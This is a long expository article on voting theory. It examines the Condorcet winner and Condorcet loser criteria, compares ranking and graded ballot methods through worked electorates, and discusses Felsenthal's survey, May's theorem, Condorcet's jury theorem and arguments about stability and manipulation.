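# The Condorcet winner and Condorcet loser criteria, and why failing them counts for less when voters give grades

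## Two kinds of ballot and the methods that count them

A voting method is a rule that turns a group's ballots into a decision, usually the choice of a single winner. Voting theory, the study of such rules, goes back to a disagreement between two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. With two candidates, it seems clear that whoever has more than half the votes should win. With three or more, there may be no candidate with more than half. Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time and electing the one who beats each of the others. Theorists now call that candidate the Condorcet winner, and a candidate who loses to each of the others the Condorcet loser. Many of them hold that a good method must elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one and must never elect a Condorcet loser.

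Suppose most voters prefer x to y and a method elects y. Much of the dispute over whether the method has failed depends on what voters could record on their ballots. If they could record only which of the two they prefer, the result is hard to defend. But a voter who grades the candidates from 0 to 10 can also show that she rates x and y nearly equal, or that she finds one of them intolerable. A method that counts grades may then elect y because the majority prefers x only slightly while the minority strongly prefers y. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki 2017) notes that almost all scholars of voting accept majority rule between two candidates, but argues that it can go badly wrong even there.

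### Rankings and grades

On a ranking ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order without saying how far apart they are. In such an order, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, one of any two candidates stands above the other, and if A stands above B and B above C, then A stands above C. On a graded ballot, the voter gives each candidate a grade from a fixed scale, in numbers or in words such as Excellent, Good and Poor. Two candidates may get the same grade, and parts of the scale may go unused. A ranking is a grading with two restrictions that graded ballots don't have: there are exactly as many grades as candidates, and no two candidates may share one.

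Graded ballots can be converted into rankings, since a candidate graded 8 ranks above one graded 6. Balinski and Laraki make this conditional on the scale having enough grades for a voter to separate any two candidates whose merit he or she judges to differ. They describe a jury of six at the Université Paris-Dauphine that graded six students for doctoral fellowships in 2015, on a scale of Excellent, Very Good, Good, Passable and Insufficient. One judge gave students A and B Excellent, D and F Very Good, E Good and C Passable, so that judge's ranking has A and B tied for first, then D and F tied, then E, then C. With five grades for six students, every judge had to give at least two students the same grade.

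Some voters give two candidates the same grade because the scale is too coarse to separate them, and others because they see no difference between them. The second reason may well be common. Researchers ran a trial of graded ballots in Orsay during the 2007 French presidential election, and 17.9% of the 1,733 valid ballots gave the same grade to Nicolas Sarkozy and François Bayrou, two of the three main candidates. Balinski and Laraki report in *Judge* that a third of the voters in the trial had no single favourite, though a strict ranking ballot would have required them to name one.

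A ranking can't be converted back into grades, because many different sets of grades produce the same ranking. In figure skating, the International Skating Union used to ask judges for number marks, turn each judge's marks into a ranking of the skaters, and count only the rankings. It gave up the practice after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. At the 2001 Four Continents championships, one judge marked Y. Tamura a tenth of a point behind the leader, T. Eldredge, and another marked him four tenths behind, but both marks counted as second place. The official result put T. Honda ahead of M. Weiss, although Weiss had the higher average mark, 10.73 to 10.72.

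In politics, a second place can hide much larger differences, because it may go to someone the voter admires or to the least bad of several candidates the voter dislikes. Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, point out that a ranking does not show whether the voter finds any of the candidates acceptable.

### One electorate, seven counts

In this fictitious example, five voters grade three candidates from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The grades were chosen so that the methods give different results. All five voters grade honestly.

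| Voter | A | B | C | Ranking read off the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 5 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | B, C, A |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 | B, C, A |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | C, B, A |

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, calls it the most common way of electing a single candidate. Britain and the United States use it for their lower houses. Here A and B tie with two votes each, C has one, and a tie-break has to decide the winner. Plurality counts only first places, so it makes no difference that three of the five voters put A last.

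Instant runoff, which Australia uses for its House of Representatives, also starts by counting first places. If nobody has more than half, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. In our example, C drops out first, voter 5's ballot goes to B, and B beats A three to two.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 4 points from two first places, B gets 5 from two first places and a second, and C wins with 6 from one first place and four seconds.

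The mathematician Laplace found a reason to space the points evenly, which Balinski and Laraki (2007) recount in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. He imagined voters who have a score in mind for every candidate but may hand in only a ranking. He worked out how high the lowest score, the next lowest and so on would be on average, and the results were proportional to Borda's points. So the points amount to a guess at the missing grades, and the guess is the same for every voter. The points put the same distance between best and worst for voter 5, whose grades run only from 5 to 8, as for voter 1, whose grades run from 1 to 10.

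Counting by pairwise majority treats each pair of candidates as a separate election, in which each voter votes for whichever of the two they rank higher. C beats A by three to two, with the votes of voters 3, 4 and 5, and beats B by the same margin, with the votes of voters 1, 2 and 5. B also beats A by three to two. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and A is the Condorcet loser. Condorcet counted the contests each candidate wins, while Borda in effect counted the votes each candidate receives across its contests, which come to 3 + 3 for C, 3 + 2 for B and 2 + 2 for A.

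In some electorates no candidate wins every pairwise contest, so a method built on pairwise majorities needs a fallback. Theorists have proposed many. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is the least bad.

All four counts so far need only the right-hand column of the table. The remaining three use graded ballots.

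Approval voting uses the smallest possible scale, with two grades, approve or not, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each voter decides where to draw the line, which a ranking doesn't determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats ranking and approving as two aspects of a voter's opinion, neither of which can be derived from the other. If all five voters approve of everyone they graded 6 or higher, C wins with four approvals, against three for B and two for A. If they approve only of candidates they graded 7 or higher, C keeps only voter 5's approval and B wins with three.

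Score voting, sometimes called range voting or evaluative voting, elects the candidate with the highest total or, equivalently, the highest average. A's grades add up to 33, C's to 31 and B's to 27, so A wins with an average of 6.6, although voters 3, 4 and 5 all put A last. Those three gave A middling grades of 5, 4 and 5, while voters 1 and 2 gave A a 10 and a 9.

Majority judgment, which Balinski and Laraki devised, elects the candidate with the highest median, or middle, grade. B's grades from high to low are 9, 8, 7, 2, 1, with a median of 7. C's are 8, 6, 6, 6, 5, with a median of 6, and A's are 10, 9, 5, 5, 4, with a median of 5, so B wins. The method is called "majority" judgment because a majority of voters, three of the five, think B deserves at least a 7, and three think B deserves at most a 7. When the number of voters is even, the method uses the lower of the two middle grades,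 and a further rule separates candidates whose medians are equal. Because the method doesn't add grades, they can be words instead of numbers. Paris adopted a version of it in 2020 for its participatory budget, a vote on city projects, and *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) puts the number of voters at about 150,000.

| Method | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
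| Plurality | First places | 2 | 2 | 1 | A and B tie |
| Instant runoff | First places once C is out | 2 | 3 | – | B |
| Borda count | Points | 4 | 5 | 6 | C |
| Pairwise majority | Two-way contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Approval voting (bar at 6) | Approvals | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Score voting | Average grade | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | A |
| Majority judgment | Median grade | 5 | 7 | 6 | B |

Average, median and pairwise majority each pick a different candidate. Such a split can also occur on scales with fewer than ten points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five voters and grades from 0 to 4, and Brams and Potthoff (2015) construct one with nine voters and three grades in *The Paradox of Grading Systems*.

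If voters 1 and 2 come to like C much more, they might raise their grades for C from 6 and 5 to 9 and 8. Both still put A first, C second and B last, so the results don't change under plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, pairwise majorities or any other method that counts only rankings. But C's average grade rises to 7.4 and its median to 8, so C wins under both score voting and majority judgment.

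### Criteria and paradoxes

A single electorate cannot settle which method is best, so theorists compare methods by criteria. A criterion is a demand that a method must satisfy for every possible set of ballots, such as never electing B when every voter prefers A to B. A method fails the criterion if it breaks the demand in even one conceivable electorate, however rare that electorate is in practice. The Borda count elects the Condorcet winner in the example above, but it fails the Condorcet winner criterion because it does not elect the Condorcet winner in some other electorates. It never elects a Condorcet loser, though, while plurality sometimes does. Doi and Nakamura (2026) restate this contrast, which goes back to Borda, in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*.

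Theorists call many breaches of this kind paradoxes, although they involve no logical contradiction, since the method has done what its rule prescribes. Felsenthal defines a voting paradox as an undesirable outcome that at least some people may find surprising or counter-intuitive at first glance. He separates simple paradoxes, which a single set of ballots is enough to show, from conditional ones, which appear only when one thing changes and all else stays the same. In one conditional paradox, the winning candidate would have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher.

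The five-voter electorate shows two simple paradoxes, the Condorcet winner paradox and the Condorcet loser paradox. Instant runoff and majority judgment produce the first by electing B, although C is the Condorcet winner. Score voting produces both by electing A, the Condorcet loser.

Felsenthal's definition requires an outcome to be both undesirable and surprising at first glance, but an outcome can easily be surprising without being undesirable. Rolland and colleagues remark that people call such properties paradoxes "even if they are only counter-intuitive". How an outcome looks also depends on how much of the ballot one sees. Brams and Potthoff give a case with two candidates, five voters and grades from 0 to 2. Two voters give A a 2 and B a 0, and the other three give A a 0 and B a 1. B has the majority, three to two, but A has the higher average, 4/5 against 3/5. Someone who knows only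 the majority will find A's election absurd, but seeing the grades may make them hesitate, because the three who prefer B put B only one step above the bottom of the scale, while the two who prefer A set the candidates as far apart as the scale allows.

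## The Condorcet winner and the Condorcet loser defined

A Condorcet winner beats every rival and a Condorcet loser loses to every rival, where x beats y if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. An election can have at most one of each, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other and two Condorcet losers would have to lose to each other. The size of the majorities does not matter, so a candidate who beats each rival by one vote is a Condorcet winner. The definitions also ignore how far apart a voter places two candidates and count only which one the voter places higher.

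The Condorcet winner criterion requires a method to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the Condorcet loser criterion forbids it from ever electing the Condorcet loser. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) specify in *Split Cycle* that the Condorcet winner must be the only winner, so a method fails the first criterion if it declares a tie between that candidate and someone else. Doi and Nakamura count a method as failing the second criterion even if the Condorcet loser only ties for first place.

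The word "majority" is ambiguous when voters can rate two candidates equally. If 40 of 100 voters prefer x to y, 35 prefer y to x and 25 give both the same grade, x beats y even though fewer than half the voters prefer x. Felsenthal avoids this problem by assuming that every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, as do Doi and Nakamura. The winner of a pairwise contest then has the support of more than half of all voters.

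### Neighbouring definitions

An absolute majority winner is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Such a candidate is always a Condorcet winner, since those voters form a majority against every rival. But a Condorcet winner need not be an absolute majority winner. In the five-voter electorate described earlier, only one voter ranked C first, yet C was the Condorcet winner because different groups of voters made up its majorities against A and B.

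An absolute loser is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last. Every absolute loser is a Condorcet loser, but again the reverse is not true. Felsenthal gives an example with seven voters and eight candidates. Every voter ranks candidate x fifth, and each of the other candidates ranks above x on four ballots. So x loses every contest by four to three, although no voter ranks x last.

When the number of voters is even, a pairwise contest can end in a tie. If one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c, then a and b tie and both beat c. Neither is a Condorcet winner, but both are weak Condorcet winners, meaning that no other candidate beats them. A stricter version of the winner criterion, the weak Condorcet condition, requires a method to choose from the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any. Some methods that always elect the Condorcet winner when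 there is one fail this condition.

Even without ties, there may also be no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the smallest example, with three voters whose rankings are A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, forming a majority cycle. Every candidate wins one contest and loses one, so there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser, and any outcome satisfies both criteria. With four or more candidates, a cycle may involve only some of them. In a four-candidate election, three candidates in a cycle may all beat the fourth, who is then the Condorcet loser, although there is no Condorcet winner. If all three lose to the fourth instead, the fourth is the Condorcet winner and there is no Condorcet loser.

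A principle that Smith published in 1973 also covers these cases. Suppose the candidates fall into two groups, and every member of the first beats every member of the second. Then nobody from the second group should be elected unless everyone in the first is elected as well. The principle amounts to the winner criterion when the first group has only one member, the Condorcet winner, and to the loser criterion when the second has only one member, the Condorcet loser. It is stronger than the two criteria together because it also applies when both groups have several members.

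### Borda's memoir and Condorcet's essay

Borda said he presented his ideas on elections to the French Academy of Sciences on 16 June 1770. The Academy printed his memoir only in 1784, in its volume for 1781. Condorcet, then the Academy's permanent secretary, probably wrote the "Analysis" printed with the memoir, according to an article from the Mathematical Association of America.

In *On elections by ballot*, Borda disputed the general belief that the candidate with the most votes must be the one the voters prefer. He accepted it for two candidates but not for three. In his example, eight of 21 voters vote for A, seven for B and six for C, so A wins under plurality. But if all thirteen who vote for B or C prefer both of them to A, then A loses to each head-to-head by thirteen to eight, which makes A what is now called a Condorcet loser. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each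 other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

Borda blamed the ballot, because a voter who names B reveals nothing about how C compares with A. He saw two remedies. Voters could rank the candidates, or they could vote in a separate election for every pair. He preferred rankings because the separate elections would become too numerous. He also proved that his points agree with the pairwise votes. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets that voter's vote in two contests, the second choice in one and the last choice in none. In his worked version of the example, C gets 26 of these votes, B 21 and A 16.

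Borda then asked how many votes a plurality winner needs to be certain of winning under his own count as well. Take three candidates and E voters, of whom y put A first. In the worst case for A, all the others put B first and A last, and A's supporters put B second. A then has 2y points and B has 2(E − y) + y, so A is ahead only if y is more than two-thirds of E. With four candidates the threshold is three-quarters, and with as many candidates as voters the vote must be unanimous. Borda thought this might justify how a northern nation elected its king, and the "Analysis" identifies that nation as Poland. So he did not regard a majority of first places as enough, although a candidate who has one beats every rival one to one.

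Condorcet's essay of 1785 contains an electorate of 81 voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count elects B, with 109 points to A's 101. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first and 31 second, and each has 11 last places, so B outscores A under any scheme that gives more points for a first place than for a second. Fishburn generalised the example in 1974, proving that for any number of candidates m from three upwards, there is an electorate in which at least m − 2 candidates outscore the Condorcet winner under every such scheme.

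Condorcet granted that awarding points is simple and can avoid many of the difficulties of plurality. But he added that it "is not strictly protected" from results that go against the majority (in the translation that the Mathematical Association of America prints).

A smaller electorate, from Felsenthal, is enough to show what Borda held against plurality:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
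| 2 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a |

Plurality elects a, with three votes against two each for b and c. Yet b and c each beat a by four to three, so a is the Condorcet loser. It is also an absolute loser, because the same four voters form both majorities and all rank a last. Since b also beats c, by five to two, b is the Condorcet winner. Plurality therefore fails both criteria here. If c withdraws, c's two supporters vote for b, and b wins by four to three.

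### Why neither criterion implies the other

Plurality fails both criteria, but a method can meet one and fail the other. The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but it never elects a Condorcet loser, and the proof is short.

Suppose n voters rank m candidates. Each voter gives out 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 points, so the total is nm(m − 1)/2 and the average score per candidate is n(m − 1)/2. A candidate's score also equals the number of votes they receive across their m − 1 pairwise contests. A Condorcet loser receives fewer than n/2 votes in each contest, so their score is below the average of n(m − 1)/2. At least one candidate must score the average or higher, so the Condorcet loser cannot have the highest score. In the seven-voter electorate, the average is 7 points, and a has 6, b has 9 and c has 6.

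Darlington (2018) notes in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* that the same reasoning puts a Condorcet winner above the average score, but an above-average score isn't always the highest. In Felsenthal's example, 51 of 100 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, another 48 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. The average score is 100. Candidate a has 102 points and b has 148, so b wins, although a is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of an absolute majority. The Borda count therefore meets the loser criterion and fails the winner criterion.

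Minimax, which looks for the smallest worst defeat, does the opposite. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so minimax always elects one if there is one. If the leading candidates form a cycle, however, each of them has a defeat, and a Condorcet loser may have a smaller one. Felsenthal constructs such a case with eleven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | c, b, a, d |
| 3 | d, b, a, c |
| 2 | a, c, b, d |
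| 2 | d, a, c, b |
| 1 | b, a, c, d |

Here b beats a by seven to four, a beats c by eight to three, and c beats b by seven to four. Each of them beats d by six to five, so d is the Condorcet loser. Minimax elects d because d never loses by more than one vote. Six of the eleven voters rank d last, so d is also an absolute loser.

Darlington accepts this result and rejects the loser criterion instead. He describes a village choosing a site for, say, a new park. Candidates A, B and C each want a different site, and D wants to study the matter further. D is unpopular on another issue, the size of the police force, and so loses to each of the others by 303 to 302. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by more than 200 votes. Darlington concludes that D should win, because D would become the Condorcet winner if a single voter moved D from last place to first, while any of the others would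 need more than 100 voters to change their minds.

For his second argument, Darlington gives Felsenthal's eleven voters and four candidates positions on three policy issues, chosen so that each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The average distance from the voters is about 42 for d, the Condorcet loser, and between 78 and 82 for the other three candidates. By that measure d is clearly the best choice. But Darlington picked the positions himself, and the rankings do not determine them. The example proves that a Condorcet loser can be the candidate closest to the voters, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. The village argument does not need such positions because it relies on the size of the pairwise majorities, which the two criteria ignore.

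### Which ranking methods fail

Felsenthal tested 17 methods against these and other criteria. Three of them use approvals or grades (approval voting, score voting and majority judgment), and in his table all three fail both Condorcet criteria. The other fourteen need only the order of the candidates:

| Method | Who wins | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|---|
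| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | No | No |
| Plurality with runoff | The winner of a second round between the top two | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | The survivor after repeatedly dropping the candidate with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Coombs | The survivor after repeatedly dropping the candidate with the most last places | No | Yes |
| Borda count | The candidate with the most points | No | Yes |
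| Minimax | The candidate with the smallest worst defeat | Yes | No |
| Dodgson | The candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner | Yes | No |
| Young | The candidate who would be unbeaten after the removal of the fewest voters | Yes | No |
| Successive elimination | The survivor of a series of two-way votes | Yes | Yes |
| Black | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Yes | Yes |
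| Copeland | The candidate who wins the most pairwise contests | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | The top candidate in the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Nanson | The survivor after repeatedly dropping everyone who does not exceed the average Borda score | Yes | Yes |
| Schwartz | A member of the smallest group that no outsider beats | Yes | Yes |

Plurality with runoff never elects a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to beat at least one rival one to one. Instant runoff and Coombs never elect one either, because the winner needs a majority of first places among the remaining candidates and so beats each of them one to one. A Condorcet winner would win the last round under any of these three methods but may be eliminated before it. Nanson's method never eliminates a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score.

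Felsenthal does not treat all failures as equally bad. He writes that there is wide agreement on a few "cardinal sins" that should disqualify a method however rarely they occur. A method commits one if it can:

- elect a candidate although every voter prefers some other candidate,
- elect an absolute loser,
- reject an absolute majority winner, or
- turn a winner into a loser because some voters ranked that candidate higher.

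His table also lists electing a Condorcet loser as an especially intolerable failure, but not rejecting a Condorcet winner. He judges the seriousness of rejecting a Condorcet winner partly by how likely it is. Plurality, minimax and Young's method can each elect an absolute loser. The Borda count is the only one of the fourteen methods that can reject an absolute majority winner.

Plurality and the Borda count are each open to six paradoxes, the fewest in the survey. Felsenthal warns that such totals may mislead, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some matter more. He admits that judgments of severity are largely subjective, and Darlington's defence of minimax shows that not everyone agrees.

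Felsenthal recommends only Condorcet-consistent methods, although he does not call rejecting a Condorcet winner intolerable. Black's, Copeland's and Kemeny's methods are the three that avoid every failure he marks as intolerable. He sets Black's aside because it violates Smith's principle and so comes close to electing a Condorcet loser.

Black's method can violate Smith's principle, as the following example shows. Eleven voters rank five candidates. Six put a, b and c above d and e, and the other five put d and e above a, b and c. All eleven prefer d to e, and the majority preferences among a, b and c form a cycle. Each of these three beats both d and e by six to five, so Smith's principle requires one of them to win. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's method uses the Borda count. Candidate d gets one point from each of the six voters and four from each of the five, for a total of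 26. Candidates a, b and c average three points from each of the six and one from each of the five, for an average total of 23. If the rankings within the cycle are spread as evenly as possible, none of the three has more than 24 points, and d wins. Candidate d is not a Condorcet loser because every voter prefers it to e, and that preference also gives d eleven of its points.

Of the two remaining methods, Felsenthal leans towards Kemeny's for elections with few candidates because it produces fewer ties, though Copeland's is easier to explain to voters.

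### Condorcet-loser dominance

The Borda count and plurality are both scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. With three candidates, we can scale the points so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0. The rules then differ only in the points they give for second place, which are 0 under plurality and 0.5 under the Borda count. Fishburn and Gehrlein proved in 1976 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Their result does not establish whether a rule close to the Borda count is less likely to elect one than a rule far from it.

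On average it is. Doi and Nakamura reproduce figures that Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated in 2000 for 101 voters and three candidates. They give the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one:

| Points for second place | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda count) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
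| 0.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% |

Doi and Nakamura asked whether the safer rules are safer in every electorate. They say that one scoring rule Condorcet-loser-dominates another if the other elects a Condorcet loser in every electorate where the first does, and in at least one more. The Borda count dominates every other scoring rule, since it never elects a Condorcet loser and each of the others sometimes does. Their main theorem is that for any two different scoring rules other than the Borda count, each elects the Condorcet loser in some electorate where the other does not, so neither dominates the other. This holds with three or more candidates, however close one of the rules is to the Borda count.

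Comparing plurality with a rule that gives 0.6 points for a second place illustrates the theorem. In Felsenthal's seven-voter electorate, plurality elects the Condorcet loser, a. The 0.6 rule gives 3 points to a and 5 to b, so it elects b, the Condorcet winner. The opposite happens in an example based on a pattern from Doi and Nakamura's proof. Six voters rank the candidates y, x, z, another six rank them z, x, y, and one ranks them y, z, x. Both y and z beat x by seven to six, so x is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects y, which has seven first places. The 0.6 rule elects x, whose twelve second places are worth 7.2 points, against 7 for y and 6.6 for z.

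## Why the majority's choice in each pair is thought to bind

Both Condorcet criteria build on majority rule between two candidates. Balinski and Laraki, who challenge that rule, list four reasons why nearly everyone else accepts it: people are used to it, a voter choosing between two candidates can't do better than vote for the one they prefer, a theorem by Kenneth May supports it, and so does one by Condorcet. All four reasons concern elections with only two candidates. A defense of the Condorcet winner criterion based on them also needs to explain why the majority's choice between x and y should still count when z is standing too.

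### May's theorem

In 1952 May proved that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that meets three conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) restates them. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots, so nobody has extra votes. Neutrality means that if the two candidates trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result. This excludes rules that favour one side, such as a two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo. Positive responsiveness means that if a voter switches from the other candidate to one who is winning or tied, that candidate is then the only winner.

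To prove this, suppose 60 voters prefer a and 40 prefer b, but b wins or ties under some method that meets the conditions. By anonymity and neutrality, a must then win or tie whenever 40 voters prefer a and 60 prefer b. Now let 20 of a's supporters switch to b. Since b was already winning or tied, positive responsiveness makes b the only winner. But 40 voters now prefer a and 60 prefer b, so a has to win or tie, which is a contradiction. Therefore a must win alone in the original vote. The same argument works for any unequal numbers. If the numbers are equal, swapping the candidates' names leaves the totals unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality require a tie.

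The theorem covers only ballots that record which candidate a voter prefers, and not how strongly.

### From two candidates to three

With three candidates, May's conditions no longer single out one method. Plurality, the Borda count and minimax all meet them in Holliday and Pacuit's version, where the switching voter moves a candidate from last place to first. More conditions are needed, and Holliday and Pacuit add some about spoilers and new voters.

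Ralph Nader is probably the best-known spoiler. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush had 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Nader 97,488. More voters preferred Gore to Nader than the reverse, and Gore would probably have won if Nader hadn't run. Holliday and Pacuit propose in *Split Cycle* that no voting method should allow such spoilers. Their more basic principle, "stability for winners", is that if *a* would win without *b*, and more voters prefer *a* to *b* than *b* to *a*, then *a* should still win when *b* joins.

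This principle and majority rule for two candidates together guarantee that a Condorcet winner is among the winners. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner. Against a single rival, a wins by majority rule. When a second rival joins, a beats that rival too, so by the principle a must remain a winner. The same reasoning applies as each remaining candidate is added.

Instant runoff breaks the principle in a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont:

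| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |

The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 when the Republican isn't running. When the Republican runs, the Democrat gets the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and the Progressive wins, even though the Democrat also beats the Republican one-on-one, by 63 to 37.

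For three candidates, Holliday and Pacuit prove a stronger result. They show that a method must choose from among the minimax winners if it meets May's conditions, a weak form of immunity to spoilers, two technical conditions, and the requirement that adding a voter who ranks a winner first never makes that candidate lose.

The weak point is the condition of stability for winners, which already lets the pairwise majority decide how a newcomer affects the result. A supporter of the Borda count has no reason to accept that. Other extensions of May's theorem lead to other methods. Goodin and List's extension, to elections in which each voter names one candidate, leads to plurality. Maskin's, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), leads to the Borda count, although he has argued elsewhere for Condorcet voting in American elections. Holliday and Pacuit leave open which set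 of conditions is preferable.

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, begin with equality between voters instead. Suppose two voters both rank x immediately above y. If either of them reverses the two, the effect on the result should be the same whichever voter it is. They call this Preferential Equality and show that instant runoff violates it:

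| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37% | Democrat, moderate Republican, extreme Republican |
| 3% | Democrat, extreme Republican, moderate Republican |
| 32% | Extreme Republican, moderate Republican, Democrat |
| 28% | Moderate Republican, extreme Republican, Democrat |

The moderate has the fewest first places and drops out, so the extreme Republican wins. If the 3% of Democrats swap the two Republicans in their rankings, the extreme Republican still wins. But if an equal number of the extreme Republican's supporters swap them, the extreme Republican drops out and the moderate wins. The outcome therefore depends on which voters change their minds about the pair.

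Ding and colleagues prove that, when voters submit complete rankings without ties, a method depends only on the margins in the pairwise contests if and only if it meets Preferential Equality and its result never changes when a ranking is added together with its exact reverse. The Borda count meets both conditions, so equality between voters, in this sense, leads to counting the votes in each pair but doesn't settle whether to count the contests a candidate wins, as Condorcet did, or to add up the votes, as Borda did.

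### The jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of two candidates really is the better choice, that each voter has the same chance of recognising which one, and that the voters judge independently. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if each of three voters is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

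The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is reasonable for a trial because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. In an election, one voter may want lower taxes and another better schools, and neither has to be mistaken. The philosopher Mathias Risse therefore applies the theorem only if it makes sense to call political decisions right or wrong (*Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, 2005). Voters' independence is also doubtful where many of them rely on the same newspaper or follow the same party.

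Even where these premises hold, they may not favor the Condorcet winner when there are three candidates. Risse, drawing on work by Peyton Young, explains that it depends on whether one wants the most probable complete ranking or the candidate most likely to be best. Kemeny's method selects the most probable ranking, which always has the Condorcet winner on top. But the candidate most likely to be best may be the Borda winner, at least if voters do only slightly better than chance.

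Condorcet's example of 81 voters illustrates the difference. A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B. If all six orders of merit are equally likely at the start, and every voter has the same chance of being right about each pair, the most probable order is A, B, C, which agrees with 170 of the 243 pairwise votes. B, A, C agrees with 169. But A would also be best if the true order were A, C, B, which agrees with only 113 votes, and B would also be best if it were B, C, A, which agrees with 130.

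If voters are right 60% of the time, these last two orders are so improbable that they hardly matter, and A is the best candidate with a probability of about 60%. At 51%, the two orders matter enough to make B more likely than A to be the best. A and B are equally likely to be the best when voters are right about 51.5% of the time. So even someone who accepts every premise of the theorem must estimate how well voters judge before preferring A.

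### Stability

Another argument applies even if there is no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Condorcet winner as stable because he or she would defeat any challenger one to one. If anyone else wins, a majority would vote to replace that person with the Condorcet winner. In the five-voter electorate described earlier, majority judgment elected B, but voters 1, 2 and 5 all preferred C and could have voted to replace B with C. No majority prefers anyone else to C. A Condorcet loser is the least stable choice, since for every rival, some majority would vote to replace the loser with that rival.

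The argument is strongest where voters can reopen the question, as a committee often can. When a president has a fixed term, a majority that prefers someone else usually has to wait for the next election. One can still say that this majority has a standing complaint, but the argument then rests on the complaint rather than on the prospect of a replacement.

Felsenthal adds a claim about honesty. If there is a Condorcet winner and all voters know each other's preferences, he writes, nobody can gain by voting insincerely under a Condorcet-consistent method. He calls the Condorcet winner a sort of Nash equilibrium, which is a situation where no one can do better by changing only his or her own action. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Here is a counterexample for Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the Borda winner:

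| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, y, z |
| 1 | y, x, z |
| 1 | y, z, x |
| 1 | z, x, y |

Here x beats both y and z by three to two. But suppose the voter with the ranking y, x, z submits y, z, x instead. Now z beats x by three to two, x still beats y, and y beats z, so the method uses the Borda count. This gives y 6 points, x 5 and z 4, so y, the insincere voter's favourite, wins. Still, no majority can bring about a result that all its members prefer to the Condorcet winner, because no majority prefers another candidate to the Condorcet winner.

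*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) shows that any method meeting the majority criterion, and so any Condorcet-consistent method, is open to what it calls obvious group manipulation. Under such a method, more than half the voters can elect any candidate by all ranking that candidate first. When majorities form a cycle, every possible winner is therefore unstable, because some majority prefers another candidate and can elect them.

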